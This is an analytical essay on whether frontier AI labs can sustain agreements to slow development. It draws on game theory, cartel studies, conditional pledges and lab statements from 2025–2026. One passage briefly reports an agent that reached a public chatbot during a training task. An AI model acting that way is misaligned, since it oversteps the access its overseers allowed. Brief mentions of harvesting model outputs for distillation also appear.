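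These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, which is largely why the prize dominates the result. In his version, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. A head start would be worth less if customers switched easily to the newest model. Askell and her co-authors also point out that late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages may often outweigh those of being first.

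Labs' financing makes restraint more expensive. *Who Can Say No?*, a paper from October 2026, cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August, and argues that this capital "bets on speed". A lab that holds back still has to pay for chips ordered in the expectation of faster growth. Martin adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown.

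An agreement can reduce the value of a head start by making it easy for the other side to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements between two states by how little defecting first would raise a state's chance of winning. Either side can suddenly abandon an agreement based on verification, but the other can then do the same before the defector has built a large lead. By this reasoning, a lab that accepts a waiting period should keep its computers and research staff ready to resume work, even though this also makes it easier to cheat.

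### Why automated research is a hard case

A firm that undercuts a price agreement stops profiting from it once its competitors cut their prices too, but a lab that cheats on a research agreement keeps the better model it has built, which continues to speed up its research. If each new generation of model speeds up research by about 26%, the rough figure implied by METR's estimate, a lab that secretly got two generations ahead would be doing research about 59% faster than its rival when open racing began, and its lead would grow during the race that was meant to punish it.

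*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg of MIT and Koh of Columbia University (2026), studies a similar problem. Two firms choose how fast to develop their models, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If either firm's models get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing here means that both firms advance only as fast as safety research. Each firm sees the other's models only when the other deploys them, after a fixed lag.

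If the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing, however short the lag before rivals see a firm's progress. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain it at any lag, because getting ahead of safety research is too dangerous even for a firm that cheats. In between, pacing lasts only if the lag is below a certain limit, because a firm that cheats keeps its lead after it is caught. If safety research moves at half of full speed and models stay internal for six months, the cheating firm is three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival sees anything. The threat of an open race then has to outweigh the profits from a permanent lead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators.

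Growth in computing power also makes a pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause AI development together, with one six months behind the other. In this scenario, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes work late in the pause advances faster than one that resumes early. A follower that resumes at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. One that resumes after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to discover a breach and respond the longer the pause lasts.

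The follower keeps the agreement only if the chance of catching a violation in time is at least (D − C) / (D − P), the same ratio as before. This is about 32% with the payoffs that Gan assumes and would be 67% with those in the example above. As the time to respond shrinks, keeping the same chance requires more intensive and expensive monitoring. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Gan had no evidence for what countries would gain or lose, so the dates show only the direction of the effect. The same effect would apply to labs that kept buying chips while they waited. An agreement that satisfied the condition when the labs signed it could fail two years later even if nobody's intentions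 had changed.

Leaks between labs reduce the incentive to cheat. Gan assumes that a follower closes about a tenth of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If knowledge spread as quickly between labs, most of a cheating lab's advantage could disappear within a year or two of discovery, unless that lab kept pulling ahead. Gan also shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could gain a lead and the temptation to cheat would vanish. Labs are unlikely to do this, since the findings would also reach competitors outside the agreement.

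Breaches of a research agreement also happen inside the firm, where other labs cannot see them. They don't immediately change prices or cause customers to switch. If an AI agent designs an experiment during the waiting period, the only record is on the lab's own computers. The first sign visible to other labs may be an unusually good model many months later, and even that is ambiguous, because the lab may just have had a good idea.

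Some breaches are ambiguous even to the lab that commits them. If a tired supervisor approves whatever the agents propose, the lab has broken a rule requiring human judgement, perhaps without any manager deciding to. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that companies may defect unintentionally, and that vague agreements give other companies no clear violation to respond to. Labs that retaliate on suspicion may therefore destroy the agreement by mistake, but waiting for proof lengthens the lag before they respond.

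### Whether the labs would rather win or be safe

So far we have assumed that a lab gains more from cheating alone than from mutual restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But a lab whose managers believe that racing could end in catastrophe may prefer mutual restraint even to winning, which makes C larger than D. Such a lab will hold back if it is confident that the others are doing so. Economists call this an assurance problem, or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

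At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer this, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, a firm that faces a low risk of disaster keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high relative to the extra profit, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

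In an experimental game, the same choices can become either problem as the risk changes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely earn 59 each, and two who always develop unsafely earn 68 each if they escape disaster. When an unsafe player faces a safe one, the unsafe player earns 121.6 if it escapes disaster, and the safe one earns 5.4. A player that has a disaster earns nothing. The table gives the result for each level of risk. The first boundary is at 1 − 59/68, or 13%, because above that risk two unsafe players earn less on average than two safe ones.

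| Maximum chance of disaster for an unsafe player | What the players face |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both do better if both are unsafe |
| 13% to 51.5% | Prisoner's dilemma: both prefer mutual safety, but each gains by abandoning it |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Assurance problem: each wants to match what the other does |
| Above 92.1% | Safe development is best whatever the other does |

In this game, disaster strikes only the player that took the risk, but an AI catastrophe caused by one reckless lab could destroy a careful one too. Being careful alone would then offer much less protection. Suppose that one unsafe player exposes both to the same chance of disaster, p, as two would. Against a racing rival, the safe player then earns 5.4 × (1 − p) on average, less than the 68 × (1 − p) it would earn by racing too, so racing remains the best response at any risk short of certainty. A shared catastrophe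 can therefore make labs want an agreement without making any of them willing to act safely before the others do.

In an assurance problem, the main question is how much a lab must trust the other developer before it should cooperate. Askell and her co-authors compare the expected values of cooperating and defecting, given the probability that the other developer will cooperate. S is the payoff of a lab that holds back while the other races. If C = 10, D = 8, P = 6 and S = 2, a lab should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 67% chance that the other will. The paper identifies five conditions that favour cooperation. One is high trust, meaning a high probability that the other will cooperate, and the other four change the payoffs.

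| Condition | What it means for a lab | Example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 67% |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | C rises from 10 to 12 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | S rises from 2 to 4 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Cheating alone brings less | D falls from 8 to 6 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Open racing is worse for everyone | P falls from 6 to 4 | 50% |

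The numbers are invented, but they show that parties can make an agreement easier to keep without making anyone more trustworthy. A short waiting period, for example, limits how much a lab can lose by keeping the rule while others ignore it. Askell and her co-authors expect closely matched leading labs to find cooperation harder, because each gains more by cheating. They also observe that repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into something like a stag hunt, since the threat of retaliation lowers the value of cheating and the promise of reciprocity raises the value of restraint. This happens when the labs satisfy the condition on d^k. In each period a lab could still gain by cheating, but its best long-run policy is to do what it expects the other lab to do.

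The assurance reading helps to explain why appeals for restraint have failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. This fits an assurance problem, but labs in a prisoner's dilemma would not have paused either, so the episode cannot show which of the two the labs faced.

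Labs that prefer mutual restraint may still fail to achieve it. In a second version of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, and suspects that the rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. If trust is high, two rational firms will very rarely race forever. Faster detection usually helps, but at intermediate trust it can do harm at first. A firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, so both may wait.

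The labs' problem may not be only one of assurance. Statements in favour of a joint pause are easy to make when nobody expects one, so what the labs did after their 2026 statements is better evidence than the statements themselves. Labs also disagree about the danger. One that thinks catastrophe unlikely still prefers to cheat, and its rivals may know this. Felstead notes that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Such a lab could sincerely regard its own secret progress as a contribution to safety, so the concern for safety that should lead it to hold back could lead it to cheat.

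If a lab prefers mutual restraint to winning, credible evidence that the others are holding back may be enough to keep it in the agreement. If it prefers to win, it must also expect a punishment that outweighs the head start it would gain by cheating. Outsiders cannot tell which a given lab prefers, and its preference may change with its chief executive or finances, so it is safer to design the agreement for labs that would cheat.

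### What cartels suggest

Cartels, in which competing firms agree to raise prices or restrict output, offer the largest body of evidence on agreements that members are tempted to break in secret. After George Stigler's 1964 work, many economists assumed that this temptation would undermine cartels. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed the empirical studies and found that many survive. Cartels lasted five to seven years on average, but the spread was almost as large as the average, so some collapsed quickly and others lasted far longer.

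Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels occasionally break up because of cheating or poor monitoring, but that new competitors and changing economic conditions are bigger problems. Price wars often began when members could not agree on how to adapt their arrangement. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that price wars can occur even without cheating. In their model, firms observe only the market price, which may fall because someone cheated or because demand weakened. They have to respond to low prices with a period of competition, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. As a result, they sometimes punish one another when everyone has kept the agreement. Labs would face the same uncertainty if a rival's models suddenly improved, because they could not tell whether the rival had broken the agreement.

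*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study of modern international cartels, separated break-ups caused by antitrust enforcement from those with other causes. Cartels that had planned how to compensate members when demand changed were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. Retaliation may partly be a symptom, since cartels in trouble have more suspected cheating to retaliate against. Changes in how heavily individual firms discounted the future also affected how long cartels lasted, as expected from the condition on d^k. Similarly, a lab would be a less reliable partner when it was running out of money than it had been a year earlier.

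The comparison suggests that labs should plan how to revise their agreement as well as how to enforce it. A limit on perplexity or a 60-day wait that seems fair today may suit one lab much better than another after a breakthrough, and companies outside the agreement may catch up. If the labs cannot renegotiate, the agreement may fail even if every lab complies.

However, the record of cartels may make an agreement between labs look more stable than it would be. Much of the evidence comes from cartels that authorities eventually caught, and cartels that collapsed within weeks are less likely to have left a trace. Labs would also find cheating harder to detect, because they cannot watch each other's experiments as cartel members can watch prices and sales. Most importantly, a cheated cartel member can usually recover its lost sales, but a lab that falls several generations behind may never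 catch up. If the cheating lab's gains compound, the others may have no later chance to punish it.

In other ways, labs are better placed than cartels to keep an agreement. Cartels are secret because they are illegal, so their members cannot bring in public inspectors or ask a court to enforce the deal. Labs could do both if the law allowed their agreement. Labs also face a common danger, which price-fixers do not. Their agreement may not need to last as long either, since the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is well under the average life of a cartel.

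## Pledges to slow down if rivals do the same

Even a lab that would rather slow down together with its rivals than win has to avoid slowing down alone. It can do this with a conditional pledge, which takes effect only if its rivals make the same pledge or slow down themselves.

Suppose three labs are each willing to keep new models out of research for 60 days if the other two do the same. Each publishes the same promise, which takes effect only once all three have published it, so the first lab loses nothing by going first. A lab that signs therefore doesn't risk the worst outcome, which is holding back while rivals openly race. A rival can still sign and then cheat in secret, so the detection lag matters as much as before.

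If lab A promises to slow down once lab B has, and B promises to slow down once A has, both can keep their word without ever slowing down, since each can wait for the other indefinitely. Labs can avoid this deadlock by making their pledges depend on rivals' promises rather than their actions, or by setting a common starting date.

A workable pledge has five parts. The first is a defined group of labs that must take part, because otherwise a lab can always point to another competitor that has not joined. The group should also be small. If each lab independently has an 80% chance of joining, a pledge that needs three labs takes effect 51% of the time, and one that needs five takes effect 33% of the time. The pledge also needs a trigger, an event that obliges the labs to slow down, and a release condition that sets when they may speed up again. Few companies would agree to an indefinite slowdown,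 and a lab that can end its own slowdown at will has promised little. The last two parts are proof of compliance that each lab can see and a judge to settle disputes about it.

### From acting alone to waiting for others

Before any lab proposed a joint slowdown, labs' safety frameworks already made some commitments depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In its looser Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend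 on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones.

These clauses reverse the conditional pledge, since the lab starts under an obligation and a rival's conduct releases it. They put in writing the threat that sustains cooperation in a repeated game, but they can also start a downward spiral in which each lab cites the other's latest cut in safeguards to justify its own. OpenAI's last condition guards against this. If its safeguards were at level 10 and a rival's at level 6, OpenAI could drop to just above 6, and the rival could not use the same clause to go lower because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stricter. The weak point is that OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival had fallen short.

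In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to keep its models' risk at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in the third version, released on 24 February 2026. The new policy describes the safeguards Anthropic thinks each capability threshold calls for, and separately lists what the company itself plans to do.

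Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

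A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated this argument with numbers. If a lab thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's, it would expect stopping alone to lower that chance by 20 percentage points. The same lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down, since a joint slowdown might raise the chance above 80%. But every lab can make the same estimate in its own favor.

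In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz, who also writes as thezvi, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. The episode shows any lab that might sign an agreement with Anthropic how the company treated a promise that had become hard to keep. It also made clear that Anthropic would want its rivals to accept the same restraint.

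### Anthropic's statement of June 2026

On 4 June, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). It added that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to "agree to stop under the same conditions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did so.

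The statement only partly specifies who would pause and what would trigger the pause. The group is large and unnamed, and Fortune could only presume that it included OpenAI. The trigger is that the others stop, so every company could wait for the rest to go first. Anthropic recognised that a credible pause would need rules for starting and ending it and someone to adjudicate, but it proposed neither. The statement also uses the word "verifiably" without explaining how to verify that the others had stopped.

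An article for the Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as an extremely complex process of AI arms control and argued that the race cannot slow down. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is a fair criticism of the wording, since a single refusal anywhere in a worldwide group would release Anthropic from the pledge.

Other critics doubted the company's motives. Outlook Business reported that Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, accused Anthropic of promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take" ahead of its expected stock market listing. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, complained that the company warned of catastrophe and then raced ahead. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, was more sympathetic. He thought the proposal seemed less far-fetched than it would have a short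 time before, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had recently moved towards stricter review of models.

### From the July letter to the November statements

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. Its signatories included people who run research at competing companies, among them Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Shengjia Zhao of Meta and Kaplan of Anthropic. Amodei also signed, but the companies themselves made no promises.

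The letter could still help labs in an assurance problem. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A lab that privately worries about the race may keep racing if it thinks its rivals are not worried, and a public list of names makes that belief harder to hold. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort must be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

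In September, OpenAI stated that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. It wanted international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. OpenAI's refusal to take this step doesn't depend on rivals, but the company did not define what would count as safe. Around the same time, Sam Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported this on 11 September and noted that the companies might struggle to agree.

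Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. Admitting embedded evaluators was the only one of his three steps that Anthropic could take alone. Amodei called this the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic was offering this means of verification before any pledge existed, which is a sensible order because evaluators need time to learn how a lab works, and what they find is useful even if no agreement follows.

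International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Altman replied that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis endorsed the essay. Only Altman's reply contained something that an outsider could later check, and it concerned access rather than speed. He also acknowledged that shifting focus to safety would have a downside, but thought it was worth it to maintain confidence in US companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Critics called the informal agreement a cartel, and the statements have since led to a lawsuit.

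Later that month Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control. According to the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he wrote in early November that the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress".

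On 30 November the two companies published statements within hours of each other. Amodei's came first and included his proposals for legislation and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That promise does not depend on rivals, although Anthropic alone would decide whether the condition had been met.

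OpenAI proposed limits on capability and said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and it thought every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. It believed shared standards would let companies keep building more capable models without penalising those that took more precautions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments might play.

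| Statement | Group | Trigger | Release condition | Proof | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Any other frontier developer | A model reaches a capability threshold | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm the rival's conduct | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Organisations across the field | A model reaches a capability threshold | Others do not adopt similar protocols | Not specified | Google DeepMind |
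| Anthropic, June 2026 | Unnamed labs near the frontier in several countries | The others verifiably stop | Not specified | Required, but no method | Not specified |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Every frontier lab | Capability thresholds, without figures | The developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards | Perplexity and other evaluations | Not specified |

OpenAI's November proposal is the most complete and the only one with a release condition that a careful lab could meet through its own work. But it proposes shared standards and does not oblige OpenAI to slow down if the others agree to. None of the four has an independent judge. A lab can name its rivals and choose a threshold on its own, but appointing a judge requires the other labs' consent or a government's authority.

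### What the labs did

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It said in November that it had made this decision at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, NDTV Profit reported. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

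The pause in training showed restraint, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down under a pledge. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, linked the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. A company that pauses to fix security problems may be unwilling to pause when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. Siddiqui reported that it had closed new sign-ups to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for Astra, so pausing training may have been less of a sacrifice than at another time.

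Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

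Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagreed about its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The project's model puts the median delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, because research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects the 14-day rule to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. These results come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but the comparison supports the view that postponing one stage of development does little if the others continue.

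The size of the effect also determines how much rivals can learn from a lab's restraint. A lab that only pretends to favour pacing would easily accept a three-day setback, so rivals learn little from it. Lifland and his colleagues would prefer a much stronger signal. They recommend pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume. Under this plan, the United States would pause before its rival did, whereas Anthropic's June statement made restraint wait for others.

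The companies also continued to release products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, then Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT on 7 October, and Google Cloud announced a Gemini agent for workplaces a day later. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the availability of Anthropic's current models.

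These releases do not show that anyone broke a promise. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, and no lab had promised to stop releasing models. Releases can also be a poor measure of progress at the frontier. Anthropic presented Haiku 5.5 as costing about 75% less to run than its predecessor, but a cheaper model does not necessarily advance AI's highest capabilities. The new versions of Fable and Mythos are harder to reconcile with a slower pace, especially because in the weeks before their release, METR was finding that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled.

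Anthropic has sometimes made a larger sacrifice. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding back a release limits misuse by outsiders and gives up revenue, but the lab can still use the model in its own research, where human direction is at stake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes does not.

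### Whether anyone can check the delay

The strongest objection to Anthropic's delay is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic has not disclosed the original date, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company will see the day pretraining starts and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised the possibility that the delay is part of Anthropic's normal cycle, since the company may have just finished pretraining another group of models and may need the time and computing power for post-training anyway.

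One reply to that comment was that someone would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic used a public promise as cover for racing ahead. A whistleblower might expose a lie about when the run began, but would be less likely to expose a convenient schedule, since staff might sincerely disagree about what the original plan had been.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, provides better evidence. In the risk section, the company told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model by over a month to better protect its weights from theft. It also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a hostile critic, believes that Anthropic moved something. The timing also supports the claim, because Anthropic disclosed the decision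 before the month in which it says pretraining was due to begin, and five weeks before Amodei presented the delay as an example of pacing.

Investors did not appear to treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise cannot be attributed to the essay alone.

The prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay, but it doesn't establish how long the company would have waited anyway. The embedded evaluators who have since started work there could check its internal schedules and confirm when the run begins. If Anthropic let them publish that confirmation, it would be more useful than either essay to a rival deciding whether to slow down.

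## Which companies would have to take part

An agreement binds only the companies that join it. Even if every member keeps its word, outsiders gain on the members while the agreement lasts, and one of them may reach the frontier with no duty to keep people in charge of its research. Which companies join therefore limits how long the members can slow down.

### How fast outsiders catch up

Suppose that members advance at two thirds of their former rate while outsiders keep the full rate. (Adding a 60-day wait to a 120-day cycle would have roughly this effect if research stopped during the wait.) A lead of L months means that an outsider working at full speed needs L months to reach the members' present level. Each month the outsider closes a third of a month of the gap, so the lead lasts 3L months. A 4-month lead would last 12 months, a 6-month lead 18, and a 12-month lead 36. If members advance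 at rate m and outsiders at rate o, both as fractions of full speed, the lead lasts L / (o − m) months.

A rule that slows members less makes their lead last longer but doesn't give them more extra time for safety work. At two thirds of their former rate, a six-month lead lasts 18 months. Members make 12 months of progress in that time, so they gain the same six months they started with. At 91% of their former rate, the lead would last 66 months, but they would still gain only six.

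Outsiders may slow down too, however, because they learn from the members' published work, and some train their models on the outputs of better ones (distillation). If half of an outsider's progress comes from following the members, and that half slows in step with them, the outsider falls to five sixths of its former rate. A six-month lead then lasts 36 months and allows a year of delay. Automated research could instead speed outsiders up. If it doubled their speed, as METR estimates it roughly did for Anthropic, the same lead would last four and a half months.

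| Lead at the start | Outsiders keep the full rate | Outsiders slow to five sixths | Outsiders double their rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 24 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 36 months | 4.5 months |
| 12 months | 36 months | 72 months | 9 months |

### How large the leads are

Amodei says the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and a three-month lead over a US rival outside the agreement would be gone in nine months. An agreement that left out one of these labs could hardly last more than a year.

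Chinese developers are further behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article therefore adds about two months. The longer figure matters more for an agreement about research, because labs use unreleased models to build the next ones. If US labs slowed to two thirds of their former rate and Chinese labs did not slow down, a seven-month lead would last 21 months and a nine-month lead would last 27.

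These gaps also reflect how much Chinese labs learn from American ones. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. This alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation recovers about half of it, leaving about seven. The evidence for the distillation estimate is scarce, and it leaves out other ways of catching up, such as buying training data cheaply months after the frontier labs paid full price. Copying can bring a follower closer to the leader, but the follower needs its own research to overtake it. The members' protection against being overtaken may therefore be closer to 13 months than to seven.

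*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is more optimistic. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. Even if the US lab slowed to two thirds of that speed, it would still be about 27% faster than its rival, which would never catch up by research alone. The lead depends on US export controls continuing to work and on labs keeping their secrets. Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or research methods, and he says the labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state.

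Copying may also have gone furthest in agentic coding, where a model carries out a programming task over many steps. This skill matters most here because AI research is mostly software work, so a company that copies the skill acquires much of what it needs to automate research. In February, Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges in which Chinese companies had harvested its models' outputs. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, in a campaign that focused on agentic coding. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

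### Where the companies stand

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their positions since September. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. In October, Altman showed employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which expected OpenAI to struggle to get every frontier developer to agree. By the end of November, OpenAI wanted all frontier labs to commit to shared limits. Anthropic's Amodei, who had proposed coordination between companies in September, now put more weight on legislation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported his argument that only a law could ensure compliance across the industry.

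| Company | Stated position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every frontier lab should commit to shared limits on capability | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | A law should bind all frontier labs | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis endorsed pacing without offering terms | September 2026 |
| xAI | Musk endorsed pacing without offering terms | September 2026 |
| Meta | Each lab should set its own pace | September 2026 |

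Support at Google DeepMind extends beyond Hassabis. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists the lab's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, among the signers of the July letter, though the letter did not commit Google.

Meta has refused most clearly. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) describes a September post in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that labs already have reason to make their models safe, because users will avoid agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other labs to do the same. *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that he rejected an industry-wide slowdown again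 later that month.

His argument is strongest for harm to a company's customers, who can switch products or sue. It is weaker for research inside a lab, which customers cannot see, and for a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

Another of Zuckerberg's ideas comes closer to what an agreement might require. He said Meta had committed to using most of its computing power for products that serve people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that other labs could do the same. This would limit how much research AI could do at Meta, but "most" could leave almost half of a very large supply for research, and the commitment doesn't settle who directs that research.

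Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has gone further and said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia would not have to join an agreement between labs, but companies outside the agreement could use its chips to catch up.

It is less clear whether Microsoft would have to take part. Its MAI-2 Base model scored close to one of OpenAI's models on perplexity, so an agreement based on that measure would probably have to include the company. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested a way to compare scores, but that was not an offer to accept a limit.

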